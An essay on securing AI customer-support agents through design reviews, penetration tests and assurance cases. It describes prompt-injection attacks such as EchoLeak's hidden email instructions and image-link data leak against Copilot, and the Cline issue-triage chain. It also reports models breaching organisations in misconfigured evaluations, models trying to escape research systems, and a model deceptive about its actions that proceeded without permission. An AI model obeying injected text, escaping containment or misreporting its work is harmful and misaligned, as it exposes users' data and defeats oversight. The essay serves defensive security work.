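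Other testers report similar problems. One team, writing on Mondaq, a legal and business commentary site, lists safety rules that exist only as instructions, tools that can do far more than the product needs, exposed secrets, and cloud accounts with too many permissions. In some cases, limited access grew into full control of the host computer without leaving a trace in the agent's own logs. A design reviewer who saw logging on the system diagram could easily have assumed that someone would notice such an attack.

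Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, says he mostly finds old mistakes in new systems. He says companies want value from AI quickly, so they connect it to everything and give up on restricting access. He considers prompt injection the main new element. Van Tuyl works for SpecterOps, which sells security testing and specialises in identity, so he may notice identity problems more than others would. But teams with different customers and interests keep reporting the same weaknesses, which makes the pattern more credible.

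Their lists still give little indication of how common these weaknesses are. NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested, how many withstood the tests, or whether anyone had reviewed the agents' designs beforehand. Without knowing about earlier reviews, readers can't tell whether the findings are weaknesses that a review could have caught, or ones that reviewers missed or the product team decided to ignore.

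The retailer's first design has two of these weaknesses: it serves strangers through an account with too many permissions, and it has an unrestricted way to send data out. It has no tool that can run arbitrary code.

### Incidents, and the trouble with hindsight

Incidents show what somebody missed, but they are a poor guide to how often reviews or tests succeed, because a flaw removed during a review causes no incident. Suppose 1,000 retailers run support agents, 900 of them commission penetration tests, and testing halves the yearly chance of a breach from 2% to 1%. Each year, the tested retailers would suffer about nine breaches and the untested ones about two. Most of the breached retailers would have had a test, even though testing halved their risk.

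Knowing the outcome also makes the path to it look obvious. Before an incident, a reviewer sees dozens of arrows on a diagram and doesn't know which one will matter. A fairer test would give reviewers the old diagrams of several systems without telling them which one had the incident. The judgements below were made with that knowledge, so they describe what a competent person *could* have found.

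In June 2025 Aim Labs, a security research group, published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711), which answers employees' questions from their email and company documents. An outsider sent an employee an email that contained instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email along with private material, follow the instructions, and leak the material through the web address of an image. The retailer closed this same channel by sending plain-text replies. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

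A reviewer applying Willison's test to Copilot would have found all three dangerous capabilities within minutes. Microsoft's designers had evidently seen the danger too, because they had given Copilot a detector for injections, a filter for outside links and a rule that let the browser load images only from approved addresses. Aim Labs got past all three defenses. The last step of its attack used an approved Microsoft service that would forward a request to an outside address.

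A review would have helped most by recording the assumption that no approved address forwards data elsewhere, so that a tester could try to disprove it. A tester who sent only stock injections might have seen the detector block them all and reported no vulnerabilities.

**Salesloft Drift.** Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites and often connect to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. In August 2025, according to Google's threat intelligence team, attackers used stolen access tokens belonging to Drift to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Van Tuyl stresses that the attack didn't begin with anything specific to AI. The attackers compromised one environment, found credentials there and moved on to the next.

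Even a customer that tested its own chatbot thoroughly would probably have found nothing, because the weakness was at the supplier, outside the test's scope. A design reviewer could have listed Drift as an identity with access to customer records and asked what would happen if somebody stole its token. They couldn't have predicted the theft, but could have recommended narrower permissions and an alert for large exports.

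**Cline.** The developers of Cline, a coding agent, sorted problem reports with an AI assistant that could also run commands. Anyone could submit a report. Security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a malicious one could start a chain of steps leading to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. According to Van Tuyl, the gap between reading and executing is the whole problem in such a system.

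A design review would have found the basic flaw here more easily than a penetration test, since the system took in text from strangers and issued commands, which any reviewer could object to. But the full route to the publishing credentials ran through automated jobs that looked separate, and a tester who followed it would have been more likely than a reviewer to discover that the credentials were exposed.

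In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. The people running the evaluations had wrongly believed the test environments were isolated.

A reviewer who saw a diagram with no path to the outside world would have rightly approved the design, because the mistake was in the configuration. A short check from inside the environment, repeated before each run, could have caught it. The retailer's test copy needs the same check before an AI tester attacks it.

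## Combining the two in one go-live decision

Whoever signs for the support agent may receive two reports, written weeks apart by people who never met. In one, the reviewers explain that the redesigned agent can open only the sender's own record. In the other, the testers report that the model obeyed 4% of their malicious emails. The signatory can't easily weigh a diagram against a percentage, but the two teams can make the results fit together by working in sequence:

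1. The reviewers work out the worst losses, change the design to limit them, and list the assumptions behind each limit.
2. The testers turn each assumption into an attack that would succeed if the assumption were false.
3. The reviewers correct the diagram wherever a finding contradicts it, and look for other losses that the corrected diagram makes possible.
4. One person writes a single argument for the signatory, using both sets of results and naming the doubts that remain.

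Step 2 is ordinary practice in safety-critical software such as automated brakes. Spring and Bawa write that rigorous testing there ensures that the real system reflects "the intended design assumptions". Step 3 is easier to skip. Suppose the testers find customers' home addresses in a log that an outside analytics company can read. The project team could delete the addresses and close the finding, but a reviewer who adds the missing arrow to the diagram might notice that the company also receives the full text of every email.

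The retailer should book the testers before the review ends. communitiesuk's *how to do penetration tests*, written for a British ministry's software teams, says teams should give at least three months' notice and expect to share up-to-date architecture diagrams. If the retailer books the test when the review begins, it will probably have the diagrams ready in time.

### One argument in place of two reports

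The argument in step 4 is an assurance case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the best-known form, the safety case, to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and hospitals have since adopted safety cases, and the NCSC's *making principles based assurance a reality* applies the same elements (claims, argument and evidence) to the security of technology products.

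The author starts with a claim about the whole system and breaks it down until evidence can support each part. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) lists test results, monitoring reports and code reviews as typical evidence. A typical assumption is that attackers can't physically reach the system. For the support agent, the case against a data leak might read:

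- Claim: no email can make the agent give one customer's data to anyone else.
- Argument: the agent can reveal only what it can open, and it can reply only to a registered address. If it opens only the verified sender's record, the data can only go back to its owner.
- Evidence: the code of the search and email tools, and the results of attacks on them.
- Assumptions: the code verifies the sender, code outside the model enforces the limits, and no other channel carries data out. The telephone team also has to check a caller's identity before changing a registered address, which nobody plans to test.

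People often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published case for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, because it presents evidence without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. A project manager who writes "0% attack success rate" underneath "the agent is safe" makes the same mistake.

### How to judge and challenge the case

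Engineers call a reason to doubt a case a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as another customer's record turning up in a tester's mailbox. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim. For example, if the test copy used a stricter mail server than production will, the agent may still be safe, but the forged-email test no longer shows that it is.

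The people who build a system are badly placed to look for either kind, because they want the case to succeed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare them to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm as long as somebody argues the other side. They recommend three rounds of challenge: by the team itself, by colleagues who didn't work on the case, and by outsiders. They cite an outside review that found a missile defence system could launch by accident.

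OpenAI has adopted a version of this for training its most advanced models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article on the guidelines, that another member of staff must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Any senior leader who reviews the case can then veto the run. The retailer could do something similar by asking a developer from another project to spend a day writing the dissent.

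Barrett and colleagues put numbers on their confidence in a seven-component fragment of a case. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in every component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If the retailer is 95% sure of each of its four assumptions, it can be only about 81% sure that all four hold. Both calculations assume that the doubts are independent and that the overall claim needs every component. The inputs are also guesses, so the calculation is more useful for finding the weakest assumption than for deciding whether 81% is enough.

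A cruder score counts resolved doubts, called defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains the notation, in which 9|12 means that nine of 12 defeaters have been resolved. The score gives a doubt about forged emails the same weight as a doubt about spelling, and a team can raise it by listing trivial doubts it has already answered. The signatory would do better to read the three unresolved doubts than to rely on the score.

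Some researchers doubt that safety cases help at all. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, who thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper case collects evidence throughout development, and that his criticism applies to cases written afterwards to justify a release. That is a fair reply, but people with a launch date are quite likely to write their case afterwards. Weaknesses are harder to hide in a short case, and two pages should be enough for an agent with three tools.

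### The completed case for the support agent

Suppose the retailer has built the redesigned agent and the testers have worked through the reviewers' list. The results might look like this:

| Assumption | Test | Result | Consequence for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code verifies the sender | Forge invented customers' addresses at several mail providers, with and without valid signatures | The agent opens no records and asks unverified senders to log in | Supports launch |
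| Code outside the model enforces every limit | Call each tool directly and ask for another customer's record, another recipient, a $51 refund, and two $30 refunds on one order | The tools return no other customer's record, ignore the added recipient and hold the refunds for approval | Supports launch, whatever the injection rate |
| No other channel carries data out | Make the model put personal data in links and images, and watch every outgoing connection and log | Replies arrive as plain text without links, but an outside company can read addresses in a log | Blocks launch until the retailer closes the channel and the test passes |
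| Employees check refunds against the original email and order | Mix 20 plainly unjustified requests into a busy week | Employees approve three | Allows launch only with a condition on approvals |

The retailer closes the log channel, and the repeated test passes. The retailer can tolerate some bad refunds, so the fourth result doesn't stop the launch. But three approvals out of 20 is poor, so the support manager agrees to limit how many requests each employee handles in a day and to plant a few false requests every week to see whether staff catch them.

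### Two launches with the same injection rate

The model follows the instructions in 4% of malicious emails in both the original design and the redesign, because the retailer changed the tools but not the model.

| | Original design | Redesign, if the assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Measured injection rate | 4% | 4% |
| Records that an attacker can obtain | Up to 200,000 | The attacker's own |
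| Refunds without approval | Up to $200 each, with no limit on the total | Up to $50 per order |
| What has to be true for a safe launch | Injections almost never work | The four assumptions hold |
| Decision | Redesign | Launch with conditions |

With the original design, the whole decision depends on the 4% success rate. To keep someone who makes 200 independent attempts below a 5% chance of succeeding even once, the retailer would have to reduce that rate to about 0.026%, roughly 150 times lower.

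With the redesign, the signatory can ask whether four statements are true instead of arguing about how easily the model can be tricked. Three of the statements are about code, and a competent tester can check them in days.

### When an assumption fails

Suppose instead that, in the second test, the tester had added another customer's number to a search tool call and received that customer's record. This worked because the programmers had left an old customer-number field in the tool for the telephone team's software, which still used it, and the harness passed along whatever the model put there.

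An attacker with a genuine account could now email an injection that names someone else's number. The agent would open that record and send it, as designed, to the registered address, which belongs to the attacker. All 200,000 records are at risk again, even though the injection rate is still 4% and the diagram looks safe. The signatory has to stop the launch. Removing the field may take an hour, after which the testers repeat the attack and the reviewers check the other tools for leftover fields.

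If the first assumption failed and a forged email passed verification, the agent would open the real customer's record and reply to that customer, so the attacker wouldn't see the data. But the attacker could inject text into the reply, such as a warning to call a certain number about a stolen card. The customer would then receive a fraudulent message that really came from the retailer, which is one of the three losses the retailer had decided not to accept. The retailer could still launch the agent for customers who log in, and have employees answer everyone else's email until it has repaired the check.

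A tester who reported both findings as "access control failure, high" would hide this difference. The reviewers can see it by tracing each failure through the corrected diagram.

### Launch, conditions, redesign or refusal

The signatory can launch without conditions if every assumption has passed its test and the worst remaining loss is tolerable. Few systems are likely to meet that standard, so the usual outcome is probably a launch with conditions. Each condition needs an owner, a way to check it and a start date. "Staff will review refunds carefully" has none of these. "The support manager plants five false requests a week and pauses large refunds if staff approve more than one" has an owner and a check but still needs a start date.

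Redesign is the right decision when the worst case is unacceptable and a known change would reduce it, as with the shared account. The signatory should refuse if no affordable design brings the loss within the limits, or if the changes would remove the reason for using an agent. Feakins and colleagues explain a test from British safety law for how far to reduce risk. Risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so its owner can stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it gained. By that test, the retailer cannot justify keeping the shared account, because replacing it is cheap.

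Developers do sometimes refuse to release a model, even late and at great cost. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release in September 2026. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still hopes to train later models from the same base, so the refusal applied only to this version.

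### Which changes reopen the decision

A launch decision applies to the system that the reviewers and testers examined. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable product and a change process that people manage by hand, neither of which is safe to assume for AI agents. It recommends tracking "invalidation events", which are changes that remove the support for a claim. The retailer can write them into the case before launch:

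| Change | Work for the reviewers | Work for the testers |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Confirm that no control depends on the model's behaviour | Repeat the injections and some ordinary complaints |
| New tool | Work out its worst outcome, alone and with each existing tool | Call it directly, then try to reach it through an email |
| New source of data | Trace the text to the tools and mark the new trust boundary | Plant instructions in the new source |
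| Wider permission | Recalculate the worst loss | Try to exceed the new limit |
| New or changed defence | Decide which assumption it supports and whether it replaces another control | Adapt attacks to it and repeat the old ones |

The first row matters because a newer model can be worse than the one it replaces, as the case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows. The retailer should lock the model version in its settings where the supplier allows this. Otherwise the supplier could change the model without anyone noticing that the old results no longer apply.

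Changes to defences are easy to overlook because they look like improvements. If the team installs a better injection filter and then raises the automatic refund limit to $150 because it expects the filter to catch fraud, it has replaced a limit enforced in code with a filter that attackers can evade with the right wording.

British public bodies already use similar triggers. UK government guidance for health security teams requires a penetration test before the first release, at least once a year, and after any significant architectural change. Broader UK government advice on digital services also mentions new dependencies and integrations as reasons to reassess security. A yearly test is a reasonable minimum for the support agent, but the triggers in the table matter more because the retailer might change the model three times in a year.

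Results from another company's system are weak evidence about this one. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a ledger for such evidence in which none of it transfers between deployments. The retailer doesn't need to be that strict, since a fault in a shared mail library would affect everyone who uses it. But a supplier's clean test of the same agent at a bank doesn't show what the retailer's service account can read.

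### What monitoring adds

An assumption can fail between reviews and tests even if nobody changes the agent. A mail administrator may relax a setting, or employees may start approving refunds without reading them. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) surveys ways to update the evidence after deployment. It finds that most monitoring papers specify local safeguards, and that nobody has connected these safeguards to the original requirements and to evidence an auditor could use.

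For a small agent, the reviewers' list partly makes that connection. Ordinary code can compare the customer number on every record the agent opens with the verified sender's number. The two should always match, so a single mismatch should trigger an alarm. The retailer can also count replies to unregistered addresses, of which there should be none, and track how long employees spend on each refund.

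Monitoring can also reduce the worst-case loss, provided somebody responds. If the retailer caps automatic refunds at $1,000 a day, a fraud that nobody notices could cost $365,000 in a year. If the support manager investigates whenever the agent reaches the cap on two consecutive days, and can switch refunds off, the same fraud should cost little more than $2,000. A slower fraud would not trigger an investigation, so the retailer should also compare monthly refund totals with its usual losses.

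OpenAI's targets give an idea of what a demanding programme involves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the models it monitors, because it inspects their internal activity as well as their actions. The retailer's comparisons of customer numbers would add almost nothing to its computing costs. But even with OpenAI's response times, an agent that answers ten emails a minute could handle 600 before anyone stopped it. That delay might be acceptable for small refunds, but not for customer records.

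### Could automated testing replace the review?

AI testers can attack a copy of the system after every change for a few hundred dollars. They can run all night, don't need meetings, and test the actual product rather than a design diagram. Design reviewers also miss many threats. A retailer might reasonably ask why it should pay people to review the design.

The main difficulty is that a tester needs to know what counts as a loss. An AI tester that receives another customer's address can report it, but it can't decide how many bad refunds the business will accept. It also can't easily undo a design that programmers have spent three months building, whereas a reviewer could have replaced the shared account before they started.

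Automated tests are also limited by what the people who set them up thought of. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) describes a team that had filled its test suite with known attacks on a chatbot that was never supposed to reveal its instructions. Two days after launch, a user got past the rule with a variation that was not in the suite. This is an anecdote from a company that sells testing, and a more capable AI tester might have found the variation. But that tester would still have been looking for ways around an instruction to the model, whereas a reviewer could have asked what the instructions contained and whether it mattered if they leaked.

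OpenAI has unusually good access to automated attackers but hasn't relied on them alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape its research systems. The company also redesigned those systems, cut them off from the internet, and now requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next.

The objection is stronger if the automated tester has access to the code, the diagram and the list of permissions. It might then flag that one account can open 200,000 records and recommend one with narrower access. But that would be a design review done by a machine, so it wouldn't remove the need for a design review. Automation may become a good way to do these reviews, and the retailer could try it now alongside a human reviewer.

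### Could a strong design replace the test?

The opposite objection is that penetration testing seems to add nothing to the strongest kind of design evidence. If a proof already covers every possible email, a tester who sends 300 of them seems redundant. Feakins and colleagues make a related point about aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests.

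Aircraft engineers still run tests, however, such as the bird-strike trials mentioned in the Feakins paper. Software with a security proof also needs testing, because the proof covers only systems that meet its conditions. The theorems in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) depend on seven assumptions about the running system. One is complete mediation, where the model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through a monitor that decides on each request. Another implies that showing a reply to the user must have no observable effect, such as loading an image. The paper notes that the assumptions fail if the agent uses a browser the monitor doesn't control, or if retrieved material carries memory from one session to another.

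Checking a proof again would not reveal the leftover field in the search tool. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI likewise concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain very capable models.

A strong design reduces the testing needed. The testers can drop most of the malicious emails and concentrate on the design's assumptions, which might take three days instead of two weeks for the support agent.

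### When the budget covers only one

If the retailer can pay for three weeks of work, it might spend four days on the review, one on turning assumptions into tests, seven on testing and three on retesting after fixes. This split is a judgement, and a team with a messier system would want more time for the review.

If an organization can afford only one of the two, the review is usually the better choice for an agent that hasn't been built. It takes a few days of staff time and can reduce the possible loss from 200,000 records to one, which no test can do by itself. The programmers can then make the most important checks themselves in an afternoon, by forging an email and calling the search tool directly. Although the programmers aren't independent, their checks are far better than no checks at all.

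Testing is the better choice when the retailer has bought a finished product whose supplier won't explain the design, or when the agent is already live and someone needs to know today whether strangers can get data out of it. It may also be the only way to persuade a manager who has dismissed the reviewers' warnings as theoretical. If the supplier won't explain the design and a test finds nothing, the retailer should give the product very few permissions, because the worst case is still unknown.

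Some security firms sell both activities as one package. LevelBlue's *Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems* describes an "architecture-led" test that begins with a lightweight threat-modelling exercise. Once the controls are mature enough, it recommends a simulated attack by a realistic adversary, partly to see whether staff notice. LevelBlue has a commercial interest in recommending both because it sells them, but the order is sensible. A buyer who can afford only the architecture-led test should ask whether it will happen early enough to change the design.

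Buying the review and the test from the same people makes them less independent. If the testers wrote the list of assumptions, they are likely to test only what they already thought of. The review and the test can also share a mistake, as when both rely on a diagram that omits the analytics company. With two testers, the retailer can give one the list at once and keep it from the other for the first two days. Anything the second tester finds outside the list suggests what the reviewers missed.

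### Signs of a programme that only collects reports

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely approves a decision somebody has already made. Feakins and colleagues also cite a critic's phrase for the documents, "safety case shelf-ware". A security programme can likewise do no more than approve an existing decision, even if every report in it is competent.

One sign is that everyone still says the diagram from the first review is correct, though testers have since reported a dozen findings, at least one of which should have added an arrow or removed a permission. Another is a case dated earlier than the model in production. The signatory can also pick any assumption and ask who tried to disprove it, and when.

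The tests themselves may be poor. LevelBlue warns against "checklist testing", in which testers work through known categories without understanding the system, and "stunt-based testing", in which they show off a clever prompt without proving any meaningful risk. For example, a project team learns nothing about how a support agent handles refunds when a tester gets it to recite a pirate song.

The record of decisions is harder to fake. If a retailer has launched 15 AI systems and the signatory has never imposed a condition, delayed a launch or sent a design back, either its teams are exceptionally careful or nobody is using the reports to decide. The signatory could also ask a programmer to show what changed to close the most recent finding. The finding is still unresolved if the only change was a new sentence in the model's instructions.
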